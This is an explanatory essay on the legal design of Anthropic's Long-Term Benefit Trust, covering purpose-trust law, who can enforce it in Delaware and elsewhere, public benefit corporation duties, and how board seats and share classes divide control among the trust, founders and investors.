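# Purpose trusts in the governance of AI companies: independence, accountability and oversight

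## What a purpose trust is and why an AI company would have one

A purpose trust is a legal arrangement in which people hold property, or a legal power, to advance a stated aim. The more familiar kind of trust exists to benefit particular people. Many purpose trusts have modest aims, such as looking after a grave or feeding an animal whose owner has died. But at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, a purpose trust holds a special share that lets its trustees elect most of the board of directors.

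### Trusts with and without beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, a settlor hands over property, a trustee becomes its legal owner, and a beneficiary benefits from it. Suppose a grandmother transfers $500,000 to her lawyer to pay for her grandson's schooling. The account is in the lawyer's name and the bank follows the lawyer's instructions, but the lawyer cannot treat the money as their own. Trustees owe fiduciary duties, which require them to be loyal to the beneficiary, take care with the property and keep their own interests out of their decisions.

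Those duties have force because the grandson can enforce them. He wants the money, so he has a reason to read the accounts that the trustee must provide, even if nobody pays him to. If the lawyer lends the fund to a cousin, the grandson can ask a court to order repayment or appoint a different trustee.

A purpose trust serves an aim instead of a person, so it has no beneficiary to check the accounts or sue the trustees. Partly for that reason, common-law courts long refused to uphold most purpose trusts. They made a large exception for charitable trusts, where a public official (in the United States, usually a state's attorney general) can sue on the public's behalf. Delaware is one of the states that now also allow non-charitable purpose trusts. The usual solution to the lack of a beneficiary is to appoint an enforcer, a person or body with the legal right to take the trustees to court if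 they depart from the purpose. However, an enforcer may lack a beneficiary's motive to sue, because the enforcer has no personal benefit at stake.

A company with a mission can also place a nonprofit above itself, as OpenAI did, so the table sets that form beside the trusts.

| Form | What it exists for | Who controls it | Who can complain to a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private trust | Particular people | The trustees | The beneficiaries |
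| Charitable trust | An aim that the law counts as charitable | The trustees | Usually the attorney general |
| Non-charitable purpose trust | Another lawful aim that the settlor states | The trustees | An enforcer under the trust document or by court appointment |
| Nonprofit parent company | The aims in its charter | Its own board of directors | Usually the attorney general |

### Shares, directors and the public benefit corporation

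Investors normally control a company through its shares. Most shares carry votes, which shareholders (stockholders, in American usage) use to elect the board of directors. The board hires and supervises the chief executive. In its account of the trust, Anthropic lists how this ties directors to investors: stockholders can elect, remove and sue them, and companies often pay them in stock. Customers and neighbours do not have these rights over directors.

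Directors of an ordinary corporation also have a legal duty to seek to maximise its long-term value for stockholders, and may consider other people only as a means to that end, according to *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* by two Delaware lawyers, Greco and Guarnera (2026).

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. This form changes the directors' duties but not the stockholders' voting rights. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, the board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. Anthropic is a Delaware PBC, and its charter names the benefit of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity. The law firm Weil's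 *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to do so soon.

It does give directors real protection. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a dispute over MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their degrees. MPower was short of cash. Two lenders that already held about a quarter of its stock offered new money on terms that would let them convert their loans into stock at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the last financing round. Converting could raise their stake to about 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors had not searched hard enough for a better deal.

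When an ordinary corporation sells control, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available. The court held that this rule cannot govern directors who have a statutory duty to weigh more than price. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), the judge left open whether a modified form of close review might still apply. He dismissed the case under a safe harbour in the PBC statute, which treats directors as having done their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The stockholders had conceded that the directors were disinterested and had challenged only the search for a better price.

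So a PBC board that gives up revenue for its mission has a good defence, but so does a board that gives up its mission for revenue, because the safe harbour does not depend on which interest the board favours. Owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing those interests. Members of the public cannot sue over the balance, because the statute gives directors no duty to them. Only stockholders can sue, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less (about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offer price of $83). The board must also report on the company's public benefit at least every two years, but the report goes to the stockholders, and the board chooses the objectives and standards it reports against.

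MPower's case suggests that PBC status alone does not protect a company's mission. The deal gave the lenders the right to name a majority of the board, and the other stockholders lost their case because of the PBC statute. A company can also give up PBC status, and Cooley notes that Delaware has not required a supermajority vote of stockholders to do so since 2020. While a company remains a PBC, the status protects its directors' judgment, but the stockholders still choose those directors.

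### The model that ought to wait

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that customers are eager to buy, but in testing it finds serious flaws in the software of banks and hospitals faster than anyone can repair them. The safety staff want to delay the release by six months. A rival will have a similar model on sale in two. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to purchases and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Waiting would soon lose stockholders money, while releasing the model now might harm hospital patients who never dealt with Anthropic.

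Economists call such a cost an externality, and Anthropic bases its case for the trust on this idea. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public cannot. Anthropic argues that the larger the externalities, the less the default rules of corporate governance will serve people outside the bargain. It expects AI's externalities to be very large and thinks law and custom have not yet adapted to them. Being a PBC lets the company's directors choose the six months. But in a PBC with ordinary shares, stockholders who dislike that choice can elect directors who would balance the interests differently, and the new board would be acting just as lawfully.

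Some of this tension is already visible. Anthropic warns investors in its registration statement that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that PBC status could cause some investors to value the stock lower. A Reuters report on the draft prospectus, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, says Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual power in cybersecurity, and chose not to build image and video generators. These decisions are evidence that the company's managers will sometimes forgo sales, but they are weak evidence about the trust, because Reuters does not connect either one with the trustees, and the company's stated reason for skipping image generators was partly to save computing power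 for research.

On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi gives a less generous reading of the prospectus, in which the company will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) recalls Google's "Don't be evil" and expresses doubt that writing a good intention into a corporate document does much to make it last. That seems right as far as it goes. A promise of this kind needs somebody with the power to enforce it, ideally somebody who does not lose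 money by doing so.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has a purpose trust under Delaware law, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It dates from 2023, according to *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, UA.News' summary of CNBC's reporting. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances its stockholders' financial interests with its public benefit purpose and the interests of those its conduct affects. Their main power comes from a single Class T share, which lets them elect four of the seven directors but pays them nothing. The arrangement remained in place when Anthropic's ordinary shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion.

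The trust's purpose matches the company's own, including making a profit. Its designers probably didn't make it a charity because charity law has little room for an aim that partly serves private investors. Anthropic describes the trust as "a different kind of stockholder". It expects the trustees to step in only in rare, extreme cases, not in ordinary commercial strategy. For example, they might ensure that the company's leaders have reason to put checking future models for catastrophic risks, or securing them against hostile states, ahead of being first to market.

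As NDTV Profit points out, the trustees of Anthropic's trust have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, and they can act against a dangerous model only by electing or removing the directors who could stop it. They therefore have less power than Vox suggested when it previewed the plan in 2023 and described the hope for a kind of "kill switch" against dangerous AI. Anthropic called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

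### Independence, accountability and oversight

Independence, accountability and oversight are different things, though people arguing about the trust often use the words interchangeably. Trustees are independent if the people whose conduct they are meant to check cannot pressure or reward them. They are accountable if they must explain their own conduct to someone who can impose a consequence. Oversight means watching another body's conduct with the power to correct it, as the trustees do with the company and as others may do with the trustees.

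If a model's release ought to be delayed, Anthropic's seven co-founders could also shield the delay from impatient investors, because they cast 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. But their wealth depends on the share price. The holdings reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* are worth about $20 billion for each founder at the offer price, including certain stock options. If a delay cut the share price by a tenth, each would lose about $2 billion on paper. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces their personal stake in the share price but does not remove it. A trustee with modest pay and no shares would lose nothing, which is a strong argument for independence.

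Suppose the trustees support the directors who voted to delay the release, and the stockholders are furious. If a simple majority of stockholders could dismiss the trustees, the trustees would be accountable, because they would have to explain themselves to people who could punish them. But they would also face the next hard decision knowing that people who had just lost money could remove them. If the stockholders didn't have that power, the trustees would be more independent, but they could be wrong and keep their seats. Perhaps the staff misread the tests, and a rival with weaker safeguards took the customers. The trustees could make that mistake twice without being dismissed, or make the less visible mistake of never questioning a release.

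To judge whether six months is the right delay, the trustees need the test results, which belong to the company. Relying more on the company's managers for information and explanation helps the trustees oversee it, but makes it harder for them to remain independent.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that accountability balances the trustees' independence, because trustees serve one-year terms and must consult the company's directors and chief executive before appointing new colleagues. By the definition above, consultation is weak accountability, because the chief executive can impose no consequence through it and is himself subject to the trustees' oversight. The one-year term is a stronger check, but the other trustees decide whether to renew it. Morley and colleagues also describe a stronger legal check,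 which allows the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, to go to court to enforce the trust. In the case of the delayed model, those parties have a financial stake in its release.

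## Who can hold the trustees to the purpose in court

The common-law objection to purpose trusts goes back to an English case of 1804, *Morice v Bishop of Durham*. A woman had left the rest of her estate to the bishop, to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. The bishop did not claim the money for himself, but it went to her relatives. Because benevolence is wider than charity, no public official could sue on the public's behalf, and no particular person had a right to the money. The judge, Sir William Grant, said "there must be somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance". The gift's vagueness also counted against it, because a court cannot tell whether a trustee has strayed from a purpose without knowing which uses the purpose covers.

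*Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952) is closer to Anthropic's case. The Astor family had put nearly all the shares of the company behind *The Observer* into a trust whose aims included understanding between nations and the independence and integrity of newspapers. Mr Justice Roxburgh held the trust invalid because nobody could compel the trustees to act and because the aims were too uncertain for a court to carry out. English courts therefore would not let trustees hold a company's shares for a public-spirited but non-charitable aim. They allowed a few small non-charitable trusts, such as those for graves and pets, which trustees could carry out if they chose to.

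### How statutes supplied an enforcer

Legislatures changed the rule by letting somebody other than a beneficiary go to court. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 312* renamed a subchapter of the state's code from "Cemeteries" to "Trusts for Cemeteries and Other Noncharitable Purposes". Section 3556, in that subchapter, now allows a trust for any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment". According to the law firm Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), people use such trusts to keep car collections together, to maintain a cryogenically preserved person or animal and, increasingly, to preserve the stewardship of a business.

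The trust document can name an enforcer. If it names none, or the last one is no longer willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. A person with an interest in the purpose "other than a general public interest" may also ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which took effect in August 2025, lets a trust document exclude that right. The document can also give one person exclusive standing, so nobody else may sue to enforce the trust. These changes apply to trusts "whenever created", so they cover Anthropic's 2023 trust. The official abstract, Delaware General Assembly's *HB 103* (2025), describes them as bringing Delaware into line with modern statutes elsewhere. Nobody in either chamber voted against the bill.

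Under section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many American states have adopted with changes, either the trust document or a court can appoint the enforcer. The model text suggests a limit of 21 years on enforcement and lets a court take away property that exceeds what the purpose needs. *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, Oregon's version of the section in the Oregon Revised Statutes, sets the limit at 90 years. These rules suit a trust for a pet but are awkward for one that must keep control of a growing company. The Oregon State Bar (2025) calls the section's restrictions problematic for businesses and adds that states which simply removed them didn't put a workable framework in their place.

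In 2019, Oregon created the stewardship trust, a purpose trust that is meant for holding a business and can last forever. According to the legislature's *HB 2598 A Staff Measure Summary* (Newell, 2019), the trust can pursue economic or non-economic benefits and must have a committee of at least three members in addition to its trustees. Under *Stewardship trust* (Oregon Revised Statutes, 2019), no one can hold more than one of the roles of trustee, enforcer and committee member. Under *Enrolled House Bill 2598* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2019), the enforcer has the rights of a "qualified beneficiary", the class of beneficiary with the closest interest in an ordinary trust.

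In Jersey, an offshore centre in the Channel Islands, a non-charitable purpose trust is valid under the Trusts (Jersey) Law 1984 only if its terms provide for an enforcer and for a replacement whenever the post falls vacant. Delaware is less strict and lets such a trust continue without an enforcer.

| Law | Who cannot be the enforcer | The enforcer's legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware, section 3556 | The section excludes nobody | A fiduciary, unless the trust document says otherwise |
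| Uniform Trust Code, section 409 | The section excludes nobody | The rights of a qualified beneficiary |
| Oregon stewardship trust | Trustees and committee members | A fiduciary with the rights of a qualified beneficiary |
| Jersey | Trustees | A legal duty to enforce the purpose |

Separating the enforcer from the trustees solves only part of the problem when the trust controls a company. Even the Oregon and Jersey rules in the table would let the company be the enforcer, as long as it is not also a trustee or, in Oregon, a committee member.

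### Bringing a case against the trustees

Suppose Anthropic releases the dangerous model without the six-month delay, and criminals use it to attack hospitals. The trustees then re-elect the directors who approved the release, and someone wants a Delaware court to intervene.

Only someone with standing can sue to hold the trustees to the purpose. An enforcer named in the trust document has standing. The Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions* also let the settlor sue, and let the settlor or another "officeholder" of the trust ask the court to remove a trustee. Trustees count as officeholders, so a dissenting trustee could petition to remove the others. Anthropic's trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution with a few narrow powers, which Morley and colleagues say is there to secure Delaware jurisdiction. It could presumably petition too, but under Delaware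 law a trustee excluded from a power has no duty to monitor those who hold it, so the administrative trustee cannot be expected to watch the others.

A hospital would find it harder to hold the trustees to the purpose. Its best option would be to ask the court to appoint an enforcer, if the trust document still allows outsiders to ask, and to argue that an attack on its own systems gives it more than a general public interest. Most people could not make even that argument, because nearly everyone's interest in a trust for humanity's long-term benefit is the general public's. Sailors would have a better claim to enforce a trust to maintain a lighthouse.

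The claimant must also sue in time. Under the Delaware Code's *Liability of Trustees and Rights of Persons Dealing With Trustee*, a person who receives a report that adequately discloses the facts normally has one year to sue. If the trustees send no report, the limit is five years from when the trustee leaves office or the trust ends, whichever comes first.

The hardest step is proving that the trustees did something wrong. Trustees have discretion in choosing directors, and Delaware treats a discretionary decision as proper unless they abused that discretion. Morris Nichols explains that, unless the trust document limits the discretion, a court should interfere only if the fiduciary acted dishonestly or from an improper motive, and should not ask whether the decision was reasonable. An enforcer would therefore probably lose if they showed only that the trustees badly misread the safety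 tests, but would have a much better case with emails in which a trustee trades a vote for a donation to a favourite charity. The Restatement (Second) of Trusts, which Delaware's statute refers to, also lets a court act when trustees fail to exercise any judgment. That might cover trustees who re-elected the whole board every year without reading anything.

If the claim succeeds, the court can order the trustees to do their duty, forbid a planned breach, make them account for what they have done, suspend or remove them, or put a special fiduciary in charge of the trust. It can also void a trustee's act, which might include a vote for a director. Money damages would be a poor fit because they are usually measured by the loss in value of the trust's property, but the Class T share pays nothing and the hospitals' losses are not losses to the trust.

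Delaware's chapter on remedies defines a breach of trust as the violation of a duty owed to a beneficiary, and a purpose trust has no beneficiary. Oregon avoids this problem by treating the enforcer as one. Delaware's 2025 act instead added enforcers to the chapter's definition of "trustee", which exposes them to liability without expressly giving them a beneficiary's remedies. A court would probably let an enforcer sue anyway, since section 3556 plainly provides that such trusts "may be enforced", but the enforcer's lawyers might have to argue the point before they reached the facts.

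The trust document can take away much of what remains. Delaware lets it restrict or eliminate a fiduciary's duties, standard of care and liability, but it cannot excuse wilful misconduct or stop a court from removing a fiduciary for it. The statute defines wilful misconduct as intentional wrongdoing that is malicious, or designed to defraud or to seek an unconscionable advantage. Negligence, gross negligence and even recklessness do not qualify, so trustees who recklessly ignored a warning about the model might not be liable.

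If a clause limits only the trustees' liability for damages, a court can still order them to do their job. A clause that limits their duties can prevent this. If the trust document says the trustees have no duty to investigate safety, for example, failing to investigate is not a breach that a court can correct. Anyone judging how accountable the trustees are should therefore check for a clause limiting their duties before considering the remedies.

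### The company and its stockholders as enforcers

The trust agreement lets the company and long-term groups of stockholders enforce the trust, but Morley and colleagues gave no figures for the "sufficient percentage" of equity or the "sufficient period of time" that a group needs. A long holding period would favour the co-founders and early investors and exclude a hedge fund that bought shares in the public offering to make trouble. The seven co-founders' holdings, as listed by Financial Express, total about 1.7 billion shares, including certain options. That is roughly 9% of the company at the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported before the listing.

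AI Lab Watch, a blog that scrutinises AI companies' safety promises, cited this clause as one reason to doubt the trust, though its author admitted not knowing what the clause meant. The wider complaint was that the public information was consistent with a trust "quite subordinate to stockholders". Powers over the trustees could deter them even if never used. Much of that argument concerned the power of a stockholder supermajority to change the trust, which is separate from enforcement. An enforcer cannot tell the trustees whom to elect and can only ask a judge to hold them to the trust's terms, so honest trustees who follow those terms should win.

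Somebody must be able to enforce the trust's purpose in court, because otherwise the trustees could sell their votes or stop meeting and face no legal consequence. The critic accepted part of this, and wrote that other groups perhaps should have power over the trust in case it collapsed or did something illegitimate. The company and its long-term stockholders are practical choices as enforcers because they can pay for a lawsuit, will notice what the trustees do to the board, and have a motive to care. The trust's purpose also includes the stockholders' financial interests, so it would be strange to shut them out entirely.

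The clause relies on stockholders to complain about trustees' breaches, even though stockholders would gain from timid trustees. They have an obvious reason to look for a breach if the trustees replace directors to delay a lucrative model. They will usually have less reason to complain if the trustees allow a dangerous model without proper scrutiny, because they may be making money from that neglect.

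The company is an even odder enforcer, because its board decides whether to sue and the trustees elect most of Anthropic's board. A director who proposed suing the trustees would be challenging the people who decide whether that director keeps the seat. Directors have their own duties and might propose it anyway, particularly if the evidence of corruption were strong. But if the trustees and the board are too comfortable with each other, the company is the party least likely to object.

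Delaware's 2025 act partly addresses this problem. An enforcer is now a fiduciary by default when using its powers, and the court can remove one that misbehaves. If the company or a stockholder group counts as an enforcer, any suit it brought would have to serve the trust's purpose, not protect the share price. However, the trust agreement can override the fiduciary default, and it is unclear how the rule applies to a group of stockholders who qualify by the size of their stake rather than by being appointed by name. A duty to sue in good faith also does little about an enforcer that never sues.

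Another provision could make the problem worse. The Court of Chancery can remove a trustee who has committed no breach if hostility between the trustee and another officeholder threatens the efficient administration of the trust. Since 2025 the Delaware Code has counted enforcers as officeholders. Stockholders who had quarrelled with the trustees over a delayed model might therefore cite the quarrel as grounds for removing them. A judge would have to consider what the trust's creator intended, and would probably be wary of letting enforcers create the hostility they complain of. The trust document can also change the grounds for removal, and should probably exclude this one if the trustees are meant to disagree with powerful people.

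The gap on the other side is harder to fill, because Delaware's attorney general does not have the role in non-charitable trusts that attorneys general have in charities. Delaware changed its law on vacant trust offices in July 2026 to let a trust's beneficiaries agree on a replacement, including for an enforcer (Morris Nichols, *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update*, 2026), but this is little help to Anthropic's trust, which has no beneficiaries. If the company and the stockholders stay silent, the remaining possibilities are a dissenting trustee, a court acting on its own initiative, or an outsider with an unusually direct interest. An independent enforcer would be better than any of these.

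### How much of a broad purpose a court can review

A judge can tell whether trustees have looked after a collection of vintage cars, because somebody can check whether the cars are rusting. It is harder to judge whether trustees have helped Anthropic to balance its profits with the long-term benefit of humanity. Two trustees could both be pursuing that purpose and still draw different conclusions from the same test results, one that a delay would save lives and the other that it would let a more careless rival take the market.

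In the old cases, courts treated this vagueness as a reason to strike down the whole trust. Delaware's statute makes that unlikely, since it requires only a declared purpose that is not impossible to attain. But the purpose is still vague, so a court has no good way to decide that a six-month delay served humanity and a four-month delay did not. It can still examine whether the trustees took bribes, considered the matter at all, or openly disregarded one of the interests they must weigh.

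The breadth of the purpose therefore protects trustees who stand up to angry stockholders, but it protects those who neglect their duties almost as well. A founder who wanted to be clearer could write a letter of wishes, a separate statement of the settlor's intentions. Delaware law lets trustees consult such a letter but does not require them to follow it. A court cannot simply tighten the wording later either, because the Delaware Code bars it from changing a purpose trust's aims unless they have become unlawful or the trust would no longer serve any recognised purpose.

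Outside court, Anthropic makes much of the judgment itself because the purpose is vague. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, published in November 2026 shortly before the listing, reported experts' concern that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She also worried that people in Silicon Valley's echo chambers who believe they are working for humanity might not ask the right questions about what public benefit means. Such an error would be almost impossible to litigate because nobody involved would be dishonest.

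Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that the trust could hold Anthropic to account beyond a certain point. It cannot decide everyday matters, and trustees who disagree with the directors would have to remove them, and might not be able to remove a majority. He was more hopeful about disclosure, and thought that investors' questions to a listed company could influence it as much as the mechanisms in its corporate structure. He may be right about the volume of information, but investors will mostly ask about what affects them, and a hospital's exposure to a cyberattack affects them only if it threatens Anthropic's earnings.

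### Suing the directors instead

A stockholder who objects to a release could sue the directors who approved it, rather than the trustees, for failing to balance the three interests that a public benefit corporation must consider. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law sets the ownership threshold for such a suit, which for Anthropic is $2 million worth of shares.

At the offer price of $83, the plaintiffs would need 24,097 shares between them to reach $2 million. The statute uses the market value on the day the suit begins, so the number changes with the price. At the opening trade of $111.50, it would have been 17,938. The statute's alternative test, 2% of the shares, would require $30 billion worth at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, or 15,000 times as much. A rich individual can meet the $2 million threshold alone, and smaller holders can meet it together.

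This makes suing the directors much easier than suing the trustees seems to be, given the talk of "sufficient" and long-held stakes. Winning would be harder, because the safe harbour that defeated the stockholders of MPower Financing would normally protect Anthropic's directors too. A stockholder suing on the company's behalf would also have to ask the board to bring the claim first, or show why asking would be futile. In practice, a safety-minded pension fund that meets the threshold can force the directors to defend their process, which might be useful, but a judge is unlikely to overrule their view of what humanity needs.

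A fund that thinks Anthropic is neglecting profit has the same right to sue as one that thinks it is neglecting safety. Among investors in a company valued at $1.5 trillion, the complaint about profit is surely more common.

### Whether the trust owes duties to other stockholders

The trustees might face a different kind of claim. Under Delaware law, a stockholder that controls a company can owe duties to it and its other stockholders. A trust that elects most of the board could count as a controlling stockholder.

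According to The Standard, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. This status exempts Anthropic from some listing requirements, such as having an independent nominating committee. What the trust owes anyone depends on Delaware's definition rather than Nasdaq's.

Delaware rewrote its definition of a controlling stockholder in March 2025, in section 144 of its corporation law. A stockholder can qualify by holding a majority of the votes for directors who together have a majority on the board. The Class T share seems to meet this test, because it elects four of the seven directors. A stockholder can also qualify by having a right to fill a majority of seats with nominees of its own choosing. The trustees' lawyers could argue that the trust fails this second test, because it may have a free choice of only three directors. La Nación reports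 that the seventh director, whom the trust nominates, cannot take or lose the seat without the consent of the board's nominating committee, and that the founders should control that committee. Founder LLC, the founders' voting company, could also count as a controlling stockholder, through its 50.1% of the general vote.

Even if the trust is a controlling stockholder, its duties are probably modest. The 2025 law protects controlling stockholders from damages for carelessness but leaves them liable for disloyalty, bad faith and improper personal benefit. Most litigation in this area concerns controllers who use their power to make a profitable deal with the company, and the trust has little opportunity to do that because its share has no economic rights.

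*In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores*, a 2024 Court of Chancery decision, is the closest guide to an ordinary use of the trust's power. Edward Lampert, the controlling stockholder, had removed two directors and changed the bylaws to block a liquidation plan. The court held that a controller who uses its votes this way must not harm the company or its other stockholders knowingly or through gross negligence. It found that Lampert had acted in good faith to stop a plan he believed would destroy value. The claim over these actions therefore failed, but he lost on the buyout that followed.

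Trustees who removed two directors to stop the release of a dangerous model would be acting much as Lampert did. But Lampert thought he was saving the stockholders money, while the trustees might know that a delay would cost the stockholders billions and choose it anyway to protect people outside the company. In an ordinary corporation, that could look like knowingly harming stockholders. The trustees would reply that investors bought shares in a public benefit corporation whose charter and prospectus stated that safety might come first. This argument is strong, but Delaware's courts have not yet ruled on it for a trust like this one.

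## How votes and board seats divide control between the trust, the founders and investors

A court can intervene only when trustees have broken the rules. Otherwise, whether the company delays a dangerous model for six months depends on who can secure four of the board's seven votes.

### What the trustees can and cannot do

The trustees have indirect authority over the chief executive. The five trustees decide together how to vote the single Class T share, which they use to elect the Class T directors, so a minority of trustees cannot choose a director of its own. The Class T directors share the board with directors elected by other stockholders. The board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company with his staff.

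The trustees have less control over the board's decisions than over who sits on it. A Class T director owes duties to the company and must use their own judgment, so the trustees cannot order one to vote for a delay. They can choose a director who seems likely to vote that way, and replace one who did not. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, and an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that this would remain true even after they had chosen most of the board (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). But a board majority they had chosen could still dismiss him.

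Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, describes the trustees' role as appointment and advice. They cannot veto a model's release, set the company's strategy or vote on ordinary stockholder proposals.

The company must also warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps. The blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, gives two examples from the charter in force before the listing: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. According to AI Lab Watch's post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier version required the company to give the trustees five calendar days' notice before it sold or transferred stock carrying at least half the votes. AI Lab Watch would have preferred a threshold of 2%. Notice does not let the trustees block a deal they dislike, but they could use the five days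 to replace their directors if they already had candidates in mind.

The trust also appears to be a party to a "Voting Agreement" that loops found mentioned in the charter. Anthropic had not published the agreement by early October 2026, and loops thought it might commit the trustees to appointing directors in certain ways. If it does, the trustees have less freedom than the charter alone suggests.

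### How the trust gained and filled its seats

Under the 2023 plan, the trust would at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then a majority of three, as time passed or the company raised enough money. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives two reasons for this gradual approach. The structure was experimental and might need correcting. A young company also often works best with simple governance, but needs more checks as it matures and affects more outsiders.

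The charter set the last stage for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising deadline came first, and TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reported in May 2024 that the trust would have two seats from that July and three from November. The board later grew to seven seats, and the trust's share grew to four.

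The table lists the seats in the order in which the trust filled them.

| Seat | When the trust could fill it | Who took it, and when | Position on 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2023 | Jay Kreps, May 2024 | Vacant since 22 May 2026 |
| Second | July 2024, as planned | Reed Hastings, May 2025 | Filled |
| Third | November 2024, as planned | Chris Liddell, 13 February 2026 | Filled |
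| Fourth | By April 2026, after the board grew to seven | Vas Narasimhan, 14 April 2026 | Filled |

Kreps co-founded the data company Confluent. Hastings co-founded Netflix. Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) noted that he had recently given Bowdoin College $50 million for research on AI and humanity. Liddell is a former Trump White House official, and Narasimhan is the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

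The table's entry for Liddell is an inference. Anthropic did not disclose who had appointed him, and loops assigned him to the trust by elimination. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, first drew the same conclusion but later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting its president, Daniela Amodei, among the trust's choices. If so, an executive whom the trust is supposed to check held one of the board seats it fills. Her position has been clear since the listing, because the founders and the holders of ordinary shares now elect her.

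If the company kept to the schedule, the trustees took about ten months to fill their second seat and fifteen to fill their third. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors made up a majority of the board. Kreps left 38 days later, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by stockholders, and the seat was still empty four and a half months later. Trust-appointed directors held a majority for less than six weeks, although the trustees had been entitled to one for most of two years.

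For part of that time, a majority would not have been enough for every decision. Under earlier versions of the charter, a separate, unpublished investors' agreement could list matters that needed the approval of either the investors' own director or 61% of the board, so three of the five directors (60%) could not approve them without that director. The September 2026 version dropped the clause, though loops thinks the investors' agreement probably still gave that director some powers before the listing.

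### Five classes of shares

When Anthropic listed, it split its common stock into five classes so that it could sell a stake in its profits without selling control. The table draws on accounts of the prospectus by Financial Express, thezvi and Lichtenberg (2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
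| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, but together only 49.9% on general matters | Full |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On a few special matters only | None |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
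| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |

General matters include stockholder proposals and the election of every director outside Class T. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, so they own part of Anthropic without voting on who runs it. If they sell those shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares become Class A and regain their voting rights. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, also have no vote.

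Employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. They vote on special matters, including whether to overrule the trust. Class E ends when Class F does, but Class T has no expiry date.

Outside investors lost a guaranteed board seat in the change. Anthropic created the seat in 2023 for its later investors to elect, so that the board would always include someone who represented them. Yasmin Razavi appears to have held that seat before the listing. Under the new structure, the founders and the Class A holders vote together to fill the three seats outside Class T. The founders have 50.1% of that vote, so public investors can't be sure of electing anyone, however many shares they buy.

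### How seven founders cast one vote

The number of votes carried by the single Class F share adjusts so that it always equals 50.1% of the total. Issuing new stock therefore dilutes the founders' claim on profits but not their control. If investors held 10 billion Class A shares, the F share would carry about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then issued another billion Class A shares, the F share would carry about 11.04 billion.

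Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and in most cases a majority decides how it votes the F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four can therefore control the result. Four founders own between 5% and 6% of the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs two more founders for a majority even if his sister votes with him. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC and has no say in how it votes.

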